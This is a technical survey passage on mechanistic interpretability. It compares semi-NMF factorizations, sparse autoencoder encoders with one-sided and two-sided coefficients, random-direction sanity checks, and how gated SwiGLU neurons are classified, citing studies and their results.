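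| Network | Factorization | Vector for each patch | Reconstruction error, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | NMF | average over the grid | 176.2 |
| ResNet-50 | NMF | average over the grid | 205.5 |
| ViT-S | semi-NMF | class token | 926.9 |
| ViT-L | semi-NMF | class token | 1650.8 |
| DINO ViT-B | semi-NMF | class token | 191.0 |
| MAE ViT-B | semi-NMF | class token | 656.5 |

The class token is an extra position that a vision transformer uses to collect information about the whole image. Its vector at the end of a block is part of the residual stream, so again it would have negative values with any activation function.

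The errors are too large to be fractions of the data, so they must depend on the size of each network's activations, and we can't use them to judge which factorization fits better. They vary almost ninefold among the transformers alone, which all use the same factorization.

Comparing ResNet-50 with ViT-S changes the architecture, the factorization (NMF for ResNet-50, semi-NMF for ViT-S) and the way of summarizing a patch together. Kondapaneni and colleagues find that ResNets have a longer tail of unimportant concepts that the other network lacks. They also find a ResNet-50 concept for hands lifting a barbell that a regression on ViT-S activations cannot predict. The first result describes the whole set of concepts, so some of it might come from NMF splitting the activations differently from semi-NMF. The second result depends less on the factorization, because the regression can use all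 of ViT-S's activations, however semi-NMF would have divided them. But NMF still determined what counted as a ResNet concept.

Kondapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that differences in reconstruction error may explain some of their results. Running semi-NMF on both networks would be a simple control, since it also accepts non-negative data. Their comparisons of ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 and of ViT-S with ViT-L don't have this problem.

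### Semi-NMF in a ReLU transformer

*A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* helps separate the two explanations. It applies semi-NMF to a captioning model built on OPT-6.7B, a language model whose MLP layers use ReLU. The data come from the residual stream in the last layer, at the position where the model produces a chosen word, such as "dog". They contain negative values even though no neuron in the language model can output one. Barez and colleagues mention that Yun and colleagues (2021) had earlier factorized the hidden states of BERT, an early transformer language model, using signed directions and non-negative coefficients.

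For each word, the method finds 20 concepts by minimizing

‖A − ZY‖² + λ · (sum of all entries of Y)

with Y non-negative and no direction longer than 1. The second term favors using few concepts at a time. To name a concept, the researchers multiply its direction by the model's output matrix and list the words it promotes most. For "dog", the concepts included black dogs, long-haired dogs, dogs running and hot dogs.

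For "dog", semi-NMF averaged 0.610 on an automatic score of how well a test image matched the words of its strongest concept, compared with 0.519 for random words and 0.783 for human captions. For "bus", semi-NMF scored 0.634, below the 0.667 of a simple baseline that used the longest vectors in the data as its concepts. PCA matched test images less well than semi-NMF or k-means, but its concepts had almost no words in common. For "dog", the average overlap between the words of two concepts was 0.4 per cent for PCA, 8.6 per cent for semi-NMF and 50.1 per cent for k-means.

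Both results are probably partly due to the setup. Every vector in the "dog" data comes from a position where the model is about to write "dog", so all of them share a large common part. K-means averages keep that part and therefore promote many of the same words, while PCA normally subtracts it. The image test puts PCA at a disadvantage because it picks the concept with the largest coefficient regardless of sign, but always uses the words at the positive end of the direction. An image with a strongly negative coefficient therefore gets the words for the opposite end.

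### How semi-NMF works on neurons

Shafran and colleagues apply semi-NMF to the neurons of a language model's MLP layers, where the activation function acts directly. They collect the activations for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a matrix A and fit A ≈ ZY, where Y is non-negative and Z can have entries of either sign. They use semi-NMF rather than NMF because MLP activations often include negative values.

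The algorithm starts from random matrices and alternates between two updates from Ding and colleagues. With the coefficients fixed, it finds the directions by least squares:

Z ← AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Here λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. With the directions fixed, it multiplies each coefficient by a correction:

Y ← Y ⊙ √( ([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋Y) / ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊Y) )

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. [X]₊ keeps the positive entries of X and replaces the rest with zero, and [X]₋ keeps the absolute values of the negative entries and replaces the rest with zero. The correction has no negative entries, so the coefficients never become negative.

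Suppose a single feature has direction (2, −1) and an input gives activations (3, −1). Then ZᵀA is 7 and ZᵀZ is 5. A coefficient that starts at 1 becomes √(7/5), or about 1.18, then 1.29, and approaches the least-squares answer, 7/5 = 1.4. If the activations are (−1, 1) instead, ZᵀA is −3 and the coefficient drops to 0 at once, whereas a signed factorization would give −0.6. Semi-NMF treats the feature as absent, so the activation has to be reconstructed from other features.

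These updates can reduce the error, but they can't single out one answer. For any two features,

y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ = (y₁ + y₂)z₁ + y₂(z₂ − z₁)

If z₁ is "dog" and z₂ is "cat", the right-hand side replaces them with a feature in the dog direction that is active for both animals, and a "cat minus dog" feature that is active for cats. The fit is the same, and the coefficients stay non-negative. NMF rules out this replacement whenever z₂ − z₁ has a negative entry. Semi-NMF without further constraints always allows it, so its answer is never unique when there are two or more features.

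A further constraint is needed to select between the two descriptions. In the multimodal study, the penalty on coefficients favours the description that uses y₁ over the one that uses the larger y₁ + y₂. Shafran and colleagues instead restrict the directions. At each training step they keep only the largest 1 per cent of the entries in each direction, by absolute value, and set the others to zero. If "dog" and "cat" each use the maximum number of neurons and share few of them, "cat minus dog" would need nearly twice that maximum. The restriction doesn't guarantee a unique answer, but it also makes the features easier to inspect, since each becomes a short list of neurons.

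*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for separating the features of vision models and classifies semi-NMF as effective but unstable, meaning that repeated runs give different features. Shafran and colleagues found similar average scores whether they started from random matrices, a singular value decomposition or k-means clusters. This is compatible with instability because different sets of features can score equally well.

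Once the algorithm has finished, the layer's output weights map each direction z to its vector in the residual stream, f = W_V z.

### Detecting concepts

Shafran and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Their main data set had only 200 sentences, all written by a language model, with ten for each of 20 concepts. They extracted 100 to 400 features per layer.

For each feature, GPT-4o-mini described what the most strongly activating texts had in common. A model then wrote five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. For each sentence, the researchers took the highest cosine similarity between the feature's direction and the activations of any token. The concept detection score is

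log(average for fitting sentences / average for neutral sentences)

A score above zero means the feature matches the fitting sentences better. More than 75 per cent of features scored above zero across the layers and models. In Llama, the average was 2.99 in the first layer, 1.67 in layer 6, 0.81 in layer 12, 2.35 in layer 18, 1.89 in layer 25 and 0.48 in the last layer. With natural logarithms, 2.99 corresponds to a ratio of about 20 and 0.48 to about 1.6. Shafran and colleagues suggest that the first layer is easy because attention has not yet mixed many concepts into each token.

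Large public sparse autoencoders, trained on the outputs of MLP layers, did about as well as semi-NMF or somewhat worse. Small ones trained for the comparison, on the same 200 sentences as semi-NMF and with the same number of features, did worse. With so little data, weak sparsity penalties gave features that were active too often, and strong ones left many features that were never active.

This comparison provides little evidence about the effect of signs. Standard sparse autoencoders also have signed directions and non-negative coefficients, so semi-NMF's advantage over the small ones must come from something else. It could come from limiting the number of neurons per feature, or from fitting each coefficient directly instead of training an encoder to predict it. The detection score doesn't test the non-negative coefficients either, because it uses cosine similarities, which can be positive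 or negative.

### Steering the model

A feature can correlate with a concept without affecting what the model writes. To test for an effect, Shafran and colleagues gave Llama and Gemma the prompt "I think that" and added the feature's vector f while the model continued the sentence. They chose seven strengths based on how far each moved the next-word probabilities. They also tried −f, because some features may suppress a concept instead of promoting it. With eight samples for each combination of strength and sign, this gave 112 completions per feature.

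GPT-4o-mini rated each completion from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency. On 50 examples, its ratings agreed well with people's (rank correlation 0.8). The researchers kept the best combination of strength and sign for each feature, and reported the concept score alone and its harmonic mean with the fluency score.

Semi-NMF beat both kinds of autoencoder in every layer tested. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average vector for 72 neutral sentences from the average for 72 sentences about the concept. The effects were modest in absolute terms. Out of a possible 2, the combined score for Llama averaged 0.10 in the first layer, 0.27 in layer 8, 0.31 in layer 16, 0.45 in layer 23 and 0.31 in the last layer. The first layer had the best detection score but the worst steering score, mainly because changes there made the text incoherent.

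The result of the comparison with difference-in-means also depends on where the descriptions came from. In later layers, each feature's description was based on the words that its vector promotes or suppresses most, so steering with that vector promotes some of the same words. Difference-in-means had to reproduce a concept defined by another method's feature, using only example sentences.

Trying both signs weakens the test of the factorization, though it makes sense in a search for any causal effect. If a feature has only positive coefficients, adding f should make the model express the concept, and the factorization never attributes a change of −f to that feature. Shafran and colleagues don't separate the results by sign. A count of how often +f did better than −f would show whether the positive end of a semi-NMF direction is also the meaningful end.

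### Three activation functions, three different models

The three language models have different activation functions, but they don't amount to a controlled comparison.

| Model | Activation function | Entries kept per direction | Detection test | Steering test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | GELU | 5% | yes | no |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SwiGLU | 1% | yes | yes |
| Gemma 2 2B | GEGLU | 1% | yes | yes |

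Detection scores followed similar trends in GPT-2, Llama and Gemma. Scores in the first layer were high for both GPT-2, which uses GELU, and Llama, which uses a gated unit. Scores usually rose with the number of features, but they fell in layer 12 of Gemma. The steering test covered only Llama and Gemma, the two gated models, so it can't be used to compare gated units with GELU.

In another experiment, Shafran and colleagues factorized the feature directions themselves to obtain broader "parent" features in both gated models, Llama and Gemma. They then measured what share of the words promoted by a parent's narrower "children" the parent also promoted. The share was 46 per cent for Llama and 37 per cent for Gemma, against 5 and 0 per cent for randomly chosen features, which supports the hierarchy in both models. The gap between Llama and Gemma could come from the choice of SiLU or GELU inside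 the gate, but the models also differ in size, training data and number of neurons.

It is also unclear which values the researchers factorized in the gated models. Their formula for the MLP layer has no gate, and a footnote says only that modern models often apply "additional gating" before the output weights. If A holds the values before they are multiplied by the gating term, its entries for Llama can't fall below about −0.28, and W_V z does not give what the layer adds to the residual stream. If A holds the products, its entries can take any value and W_V z does give what the layer adds. The second reading fits the rest of the method better. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), which uses the same factorization to find concepts and erase them from a model's weights, describes its data as "post-nonlinearity" activations, which could mean either.

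On a cautious reading, semi-NMF works on small data sets in models with quite different activation functions. Barez and colleagues, including Shafran and Geva, conclude in a review that it is competitive with sparse autoencoders in small evaluations, but that systematic comparisons at large scale "remain limited". Shafran and colleagues tested at most 500 features per layer and left open whether the method extends to thousands. They omitted PCA because earlier studies had found it worse than sparse autoencoders at steering. They also did not run NMF on the same neurons with the negative values removed, a comparison that would show whether signed directions are worth having on GELU neurons.

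### What non-negative coefficients still assume

When directions can have entries of either sign, requiring non-negative coefficients barely affects how well a factorization can fit, since one extra direction can compensate. The requirement mainly affects what a feature means. In PCA, z and −z are the same direction, so the choice of sign is arbitrary. In semi-NMF, a feature is either absent or present to some degree, and only in the direction of z.

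This gives zero a special meaning. For neurons, zero naturally means "absent", because a GELU neuron outputs almost nothing when it is firmly off, and a gated neuron outputs nothing when either factor is zero. The residual stream has no comparable point. If all its vectors share a constant part, as in the "dog" data, semi-NMF has to use a feature to represent that part or mix it into the other features. Subtracting the average first removes the constant, but then a coefficient of zero means "average" instead of "absent".

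When directions are signed, non-negative coefficients are also not enough to ensure that features describe the parts of a whole. Shafran and colleagues justify these coefficients with an argument from the original work on NMF, that features which only add will describe parts, but the argument requires non-negative directions too. Suppose two features have the directions (2, 1) and (1, −1) and both are present with strength 1. The activations are (3, 0), so the second neuron is silent although both features use it. This could not happen in an exact NMF, where a silent neuron rules out every feature that uses it.

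A feature with a positive, additive coefficient can still raise some outputs while suppressing others. Shafran and colleagues found that the features for the seven days of the week share a core set of neurons and that each also has neurons of its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the shared neurons raised the scores of all seven day names by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to Tuesday raised the score of "Tuesday" by 0.5 and lowered those of the other six by between 2.2 and 3.3. A "Tuesday" feature can therefore act mostly by lowering the scores of the other days.

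If a network represents warm and cold as the two ends of one direction, semi-NMF needs two features, z and −z, to describe it. Semi-NMF also returns two features when the network has two unrelated features that happen to point in opposite directions, so we can't tell from its output whether a network uses negative coefficients.

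## Sparse dictionaries with one-sided and two-sided coefficients

Semi-NMF always splits "warm versus cold" into two features, whether or not the network does. Most sparse autoencoders do the same, but only because of their encoder's own activation function. Researchers can change that function to train otherwise identical dictionaries with and without negative coefficients.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

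A sparse autoencoder handles one activation vector, a, at a time. The version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe in *Towards Monosemanticity* has four steps:

1. Subtract a constant vector b from a.
2. Multiply the result by an encoder matrix W and add a constant for each feature: p = W(a − b) + c.
3. Apply the encoder's own activation function, here ReLU, to get the coefficients: y = ReLU(p).
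4. Rebuild the activation vector from the feature directions: â = b + y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + …

Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions together to minimize the average of

‖a − â‖² + λ(y₁ + y₂ + …)

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors and the second penalizes large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions to compensate.

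The encoder only approximates the best coefficients. Finding the few directions that best rebuild a vector is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Bricken and colleagues preferred the approximation partly because it works on billions of activation vectors. They also worried that a stronger method might find features that the network cannot access, since the network's layers are about as simple as the encoder.

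This objective doesn't refer to individual neurons, so the coefficients and the loss stay the same if we rotate every activation vector and rotate b, W and the directions to match. The network's activation function can therefore affect a sparse autoencoder only through how the activation vectors are arranged in space. A zero at a single neuron has no special role, although it is very informative for NMF. NMF doesn't have the same rotation property, because a rotation can make non-negative data negative.

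### The encoder's activation function is a second choice

*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives the common encoder functions from a single procedure. The procedure starts with all coefficients at zero and takes one step in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error fastest, which gives a score p for each feature. It then chooses the coefficients closest to these scores, given some penalty or limit on the coefficients. A sparse autoencoder does the same in one pass, with trained weights in place of the exact step.

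The table applies each function to the scores (3, 1, 0.4, −2).

| Encoder function | Penalty or limit | Negative coefficients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with threshold 0.5 | 0.5 times the sum of the coefficients | no | (2.5, 0.5, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU with threshold 0.5 | a fixed charge for each non-zero coefficient | no | (3, 1, 0, 0) |
| TopK, k = 2 | at most two non-zero coefficients | no | (3, 1, 0, 0) |
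| AbsTopK, k = 2 | at most two non-zero coefficients | yes | (3, 0, 0, −2) |

For JumpReLU, keeping a coefficient adds a fixed penalty λ, and dropping a score p adds p²/2 to the error. Keeping the score minimizes the total when p is above √(2λ), so a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 0.125. TopK usually includes a ReLU, but Zhu and colleagues point out that the ReLU rarely changes the result. A dictionary has far more than k features, so at least k scores are nearly always positive.

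Under the first three functions, a concept and its opposite need two dictionary entries, z and −z, while AbsTopK can represent both with one entry whose coefficient is positive or negative. Adding a single extra direction, which makes up for non-negative coefficients in ordinary semi-NMF, doesn't help here because it raises all the other coefficients too, so the result is no longer sparse. A one-sided dictionary may therefore need up to twice as many entries to match a two-sided one with the same number of active features.

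One-sided encoders also have an advantage when feature directions overlap. The overlap can give an absent feature a non-zero score, and ReLU removes this interference when it is negative. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, note that earlier definitions of a represented feature rely on this. Shi and colleagues give the clearest example, in which two features push a single dimension in opposite directions. A linear readout recovers at most half of each feature's variance, but a ReLU readout recovers nearly all of it if the features are rare enough. A two-sided dictionary would describe the pair with one entry, even if the features were unrelated.

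### Signed directions from a ReLU layer

Bricken and colleagues applied their one-sided autoencoder to a transformer with a single layer of 512 ReLU neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. The activations and the coefficients are non-negative, but the directions can have entries of either sign.

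The negative entries in a feature's direction can be large. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the tokens that activate the feature. The three entries with the largest absolute values in this feature's direction are all negative.

The feature's direction can have negative entries even in a ReLU layer, because the autoencoder has a constant background, b. The argument from solitary features does not rule them out, since it assumes there is no background. If the feature has a strength of 5 and an entry of −0.2 at some neuron, it lowers that neuron's activation by 1, which is possible whenever the background and the other active features together contribute at least 1. NMF cannot express negative entries, so it would have to describe the same change as other features becoming weaker on Arabic text. Some negative entries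 may also be approximation errors, because nothing in the loss requires the rebuilt activations to be non-negative.

One of the researchers scored the interpretability of features and neurons without knowing which was which. The examples came from the whole range of each unit's activity, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if one inspects only the strongest examples. He scored 412 ranges of activity from 162 features and neurons. A score above 8 meant that the feature was quite interpretable, and 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons.

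In one test, a language model used descriptions of features and neurons to predict which tokens they promote. It was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Replacing the neurons' activations with the dictionary's reconstructions preserved 79 per cent of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions.

These results show that a privileged basis and non-negative activations were not enough to make this network's neurons interpretable. They don't show that signed directions were necessary, because the comparison was with individual neurons, not a non-negative dictionary of the same size.

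Bricken and colleagues also trained a dictionary on a copy of the transformer with shuffled weights. Many of this dictionary's features responded to a single token, and the researchers could not make much sense of the others. The richer features therefore depend on what the transformer learned, not only on patterns in the text.

### Tests of two-sided coefficients

Zhu and colleagues trained JumpReLU, TopK and AbsTopK dictionaries on four language models with 70 million to 4 billion parameters. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most levels of sparsity. In sentence pairs that differed by only one word, an AbsTopK feature was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". This fits a single gender axis, but two unrelated features pointing in opposite directions could produce the same pattern.

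They also used the features to make two of the models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma2-2B, refuse harmful requests. At the four layers tested, AbsTopK beat TopK by 0.4 to 3.1 points out of 100 on a safety test. It also preserved more general knowledge, scoring 0.7 to 2.5 points higher than TopK on a multiple-choice exam. Difference-in-means, which needs labelled examples, did about as well as AbsTopK.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) later got a different result in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They gave both encoders 4,096 dictionary entries, 40 active features and the same training procedure, then trained each several times from different random starting points and compared the dictionaries. They used artificial data with known features, a language model (Pythia-160M) and an image model (DINOv2).

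| Data | Encoder | Reconstruction error | Similarity of directions between runs | Overlap of active features between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 |
| Artificial | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |

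AbsTopK's large advantage on the artificial data is unsurprising, because the true coefficients there are equally likely to be positive or negative. On the real models, AbsTopK gave more stable dictionaries but slightly worse reconstructions. Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training explain why their results conflict with those of Zhu and colleagues.

The worse reconstructions must come from the encoder or from training, not from the two-sided rule alone. AbsTopK allows any coefficients that TopK can produce, so with the best possible coefficients it could never do worse. One possible cause is negative interference. Suppose three directions lie at 120 degrees to one another in a plane, and the activation vector is the first of them, z₁. If the encoder uses the directions themselves as weights, the scores are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. TopK with k = 2 and a ReLU returns (1, 0, 0),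 which is exact. AbsTopK with k = 2 also keeps one of the false scores of −0.5. AbsTopK would do better if the network used negative coefficients. For the vector −z₁, the scores are −1, 0.5 and 0.5. AbsTopK with k = 1 is then exact, while TopK with k = 2 returns (0, 0.5, 0.5) and reconstructs the vector at only half its length.

On this reading, the results for real models may mean that most of their features are one-sided, but that enough are two-sided to make AbsTopK's dictionaries more stable. Other explanations are possible, and neither study decomposed neuron activations, whose signs the network's activation function would limit directly.

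*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite kind of artificial test, in which all the true coefficients were positive. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features across a whole batch of inputs instead of for each input, is also one-sided but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, so the right sign rule was not sufficient. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43 per cent, and the three other one-sided encoders recovered 7 to 9 per cent.

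The two studies of real models also disagree about editing. In a test that zeroes a feature to remove an unwanted correlation from a classifier, Zhu and colleagues found AbsTopK clearly better, while Nelson and colleagues measured 0.330 for AbsTopK and 0.381 for TopK. Nelson and colleagues note that the test may favor TopK, because a zero coefficient in TopK means that the concept is absent. In a two-sided dictionary, zeroing a gender feature removes both "man" and "woman".

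### Which concepts an encoder can isolate

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines an assumption that encoders make besides sign, the shape of the region of activation space in which each feature is active. With ReLU or JumpReLU, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a feature can respond to one concept alone only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. With TopK, a feature is active when its score is among the k largest, so its region is made of pyramids that depend on the competing features. With AbsTopK, if the encoder has no constant terms, the region also includes the mirror image of each pyramid.

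The SpaDE encoder measures the distance from the activation vector to each of a set of learned points. It turns these distances into non-negative coefficients that add up to 1, most of them zero. Its reconstructions are therefore weighted averages of dictionary entries, which form a bounded set. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts this set with the unbounded cone that ordinary one-sided dictionaries produce.

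In their first experiment, Hindupur and colleagues used clusters of points in a plane, with each cluster representing a concept. Some clusters were closer to the origin, and no straight line could separate them from the others. The researchers scored each feature by F1, which combines how often the feature is right when active with how much of the concept it covers. ReLU and JumpReLU reached a perfect 1 on a separable concept but at most 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK did somewhat poorly on both, while SpaDE's best features scored 1 on both.

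The second experiment used five concepts, of dimension 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. TopK activates the same number of features, k, for every input. It reduced the error on a concept to below 20 per cent of that concept's variance only when k was larger than the concept's dimension. The other three encoders could use more features for the more complex concepts.

On DINOv2's representations of photographs from ten classes, SpaDE's features again matched single classes best, with perfect scores for four classes, including French horns and gas pumps. All these tests favor an encoder based on distances, because the concepts are clusters that never occur together. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this and don't present SpaDE as the best encoder in general.

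If a dictionary recovers clearer features from one network than from another with a different activation function, the first network may have clearer features, or its features may just be arranged in a way that suits the encoder. Repeating the comparison with several encoders would help distinguish these explanations.

### How sparse the neurons are

The network's activation function has a much more direct effect on how many neurons output exactly zero. *Stochastic activations* (2025) compares versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, and *BitSparse* (2026) measures two models that use squared ReLU, which squares positive pre-activations and sets negative ones to zero.

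| Model | Activation function | Activations that are exactly zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | ReLU | 94.8% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | SiLU | 0.0002% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | SiLU, then ReLU in fine-tuning | 79.9% |
| Modded-NanoGPT, 162 million parameters | squared ReLU | about 82% |
| Nemotron-H, 8 billion parameters | squared ReLU | 92.7% |

In Modded-NanoGPT, about 50 per cent of activations were exactly zero at the start of training, as expected when random weights make half the pre-activations negative. The share rose quickly during training, so training produces many of the zeros that the activation function makes possible.

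The 94.8 per cent figure overstates how selective the neurons are. *Stochastic activations* reports that a large fraction of the neurons in the ReLU model have input weights close to zero and are never used. If half the neurons were unused, for example, the others would be zero about 90 per cent of the time.

GELU is exactly zero only when the pre-activation is zero, so it gives almost no exact zeros either. The same is true of SwiGLU, which *Prox* (2026) calls the most widely adopted gated unit, citing models such as Qwen3 and Mistral. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) notes that networks with these activation functions are still effectively sparse, because many of their activations are close to zero.

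Whether zeros are exact or approximate matters for NMF but not for a sparse autoencoder. Sparse neurons also don't imply sparse features. A feature spread over 27 neurons activates all of them at once, so a layer with dense activations could contain just one active feature.

Researchers could test whether the activation function changes what a dictionary recovers by training networks that differ only in that function and fitting the same kind of dictionary to each. None of the dictionary studies described here does this with language models. Zhu and colleagues used models with GELU and with gated units, but these models also differ in size, training data and design. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) measures accuracy and sparsity for six activation functions, including ReLU and GELU, in four kinds of network. Networks like these would suit the test.

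### Dictionaries with mostly random directions

Even a matched comparison would need a way to tell whether a dictionary has found real features. Korznikov and colleagues tested the usual measures on dictionaries whose training they had deliberately restricted. They trained BatchTopK dictionaries with 73,728 features on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 160 features active at a time. In some, they fixed the directions or the encoder at random values. In others, they let each direction move but required it to keep a minimum cosine similarity to its random starting point.

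| Dictionary | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one feature | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions within 0.80 of random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions within 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Directions within 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

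The editing test swaps coefficients between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. In another test, a language model described each feature and predicted which texts would activate it. Its accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary and 0.88 for the one whose directions stayed within 0.80 of their starting points.

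The restricted dictionaries perform almost as well as the fully trained ones. Across several layers, models and encoders, the fully trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at detecting concepts in 21 comparisons and at editing facts in 20.

A direction of length 1 that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.80 with its random start can still have a component of 0.6 along something it learned. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a strong resemblance. At a limit of 0.95, the learned component can still reach 0.31. Dictionaries with fixed directions can't learn new directions, but their encoders still learn when each feature should be active, which is mainly what the detection and description tests measure. The random encoder is therefore the stricter control for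 those two tests. It still detected concepts with an accuracy of 0.638, though only about 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7 on the description test.

These results make small differences between dictionaries hard to interpret. On Pythia-160M, TopK and AbsTopK detected concepts with accuracies of 0.909 and 0.906, a gap much smaller than the one between trained and random directions in Gemma. Comparisons across activation functions are also ambiguous. If a dictionary for a ReLU network scored 0.05 higher than one for a GELU network, the ReLU network might have clearer features, or its activations might be easier to describe with any directions, even random ones. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to test random directions on each network and compare how much the trained dictionaries improve on them. The same control would be useful when comparing semi-NMF with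 sparse autoencoders.

Agreement between independent runs is harder to explain by chance, because runs with different random starts can share only what they learn. If every direction kept a component of 0.8 along its random starting direction, two runs that learned identical components would still have a similarity of only about 0.36. Nelson and colleagues measured 0.81 to 0.87 on real models. Their dictionaries must have learned much of their directions from the data, though this doesn't establish that the network uses those directions.

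## Gated neurons and their four sign combinations

The factorizations and dictionaries described so far represent each neuron by one number per input, its activation. In a gated unit, the activation is the product of two values, so different pairs of values can produce the same activation. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) finds that gating mainly helps a network fit its training data faster. Gating also makes the sign of a neuron's activation harder to interpret.

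### A SwiGLU neuron in numbers

A SwiGLU neuron reads the residual stream along two directions and writes along a third. If x is the stream's vector after a normalization step, the neuron adds

Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out

to the stream. Swish is another name for SiLU. As before, u is the gate's pre-activation, here w_gate · x, and v is the linear value, w_in · x, so the activation is Swish(u) · v.

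Suppose w_gate is (1, 0) and w_in is (0, 1), so that u and v are simply the two entries of x.

| Input x | Gate | Linear value | Swish(u) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | positive | positive | 1.76 | 5.28 |
| (2, −3) | positive | negative | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| (−2, 3) | negative | positive | −0.24 | −0.72 |
| (−2, −3) | negative | negative | −0.24 | 0.72 |

The activation is positive when u and v have the same sign and negative when their signs differ, so the neuron adds a multiple of w_out in the first case and subtracts a multiple of it in the second.

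A negative gate gives weaker activations because Swish never falls below about −0.28. For a given v, a gate at u gives an activation e^u times as large in magnitude as a gate at −u. This ratio is about 7.4 at u = 2 and about 150 at u = 5, but only 1.6 at u = 0.5, so positive and negative gates give nearly equal magnitudes when the gate is close to zero. A large v can still produce a sizeable activation when the gate is negative. In bilinear layers, which have no activation function on the gate, all four sign combinations are equally strong.

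If the gate used a ReLU instead, as in ReGLU, the last two activations in the table would be exactly zero and the first two would be 6 and −6. A ReLU inside a gated unit therefore doesn't make the activations non-negative.

The sign of a gated neuron's activation is also partly a convention. If we reverse both w_in and w_out, every activation changes sign, but the neuron adds the same vectors to the residual stream. This doesn't hold for ReLU and GELU neurons, because reversing their input weights changes what they compute. Gated neurons still form a privileged basis, but the choice of positive direction along each axis is arbitrary.

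### Six classes of neuron

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, classify neurons by the cosine similarity of their output weights w_out with their input weights w_in and with their gate weights w_gate. They treat values between −0.5 and 0.5 as roughly zero. For w_gate, only the absolute value of the similarity matters, because reversing both w_in and w_out would change its sign without changing the neuron's output.

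| Class | w_in and w_out | w_gate and w_out | Share of neurons in OLMo-7B-0424 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | similar | aligned | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | similar | unrelated | 34.7% |
| Depletion | opposite | aligned | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | opposite | unrelated | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | unrelated | aligned | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | unrelated | unrelated | 54.6% |

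A conditional enrichment neuron amplifies one direction in the stream when another direction opens its gate. Suppose its gate responds when a verb is likely to come next, and w_in and w_out both point towards the word "review". When the gate is open and the stream points towards "review", the neuron pushes it further that way. When the stream points away from "review", v is negative and the neuron pushes it further away, so the neuron's negative activations are as meaningful as its positive ones. A conditional depletion neuron instead pushes the stream back towards zero along that direction. In a proportional change neuron, w_out lies along the gate's direction, and v determines how much of it the neuron adds or subtracts.

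These alignments are far too strong to be due to chance. OLMo-7B's weight vectors have 4,096 entries, and two random vectors of that length typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016. The cut-off of 0.5 is a choice, though, and Gerstner and Schütze call it permissive. Many neurons in the orthogonal class have similarities clearly different from zero.

The survey covers twelve models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. Gemma uses GEGLU and the others use SwiGLU. In all twelve, the median similarity between w_in and w_out is positive in the early layers and negative at the end. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write along a direction they read, rising to half in layers 7 to 11, and more than 80 per cent of these are conditional enrichment neurons. The few such neurons in the late layers are more often proportional change or depletion neurons. Some models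 depart from this pattern. In Yi-6B, conditional enrichment neurons make up 68 per cent of the first layer, almost disappear after it, and return in the middle layers. In OLMo-1B, conditional depletion neurons make up 17 per cent of one middle layer.

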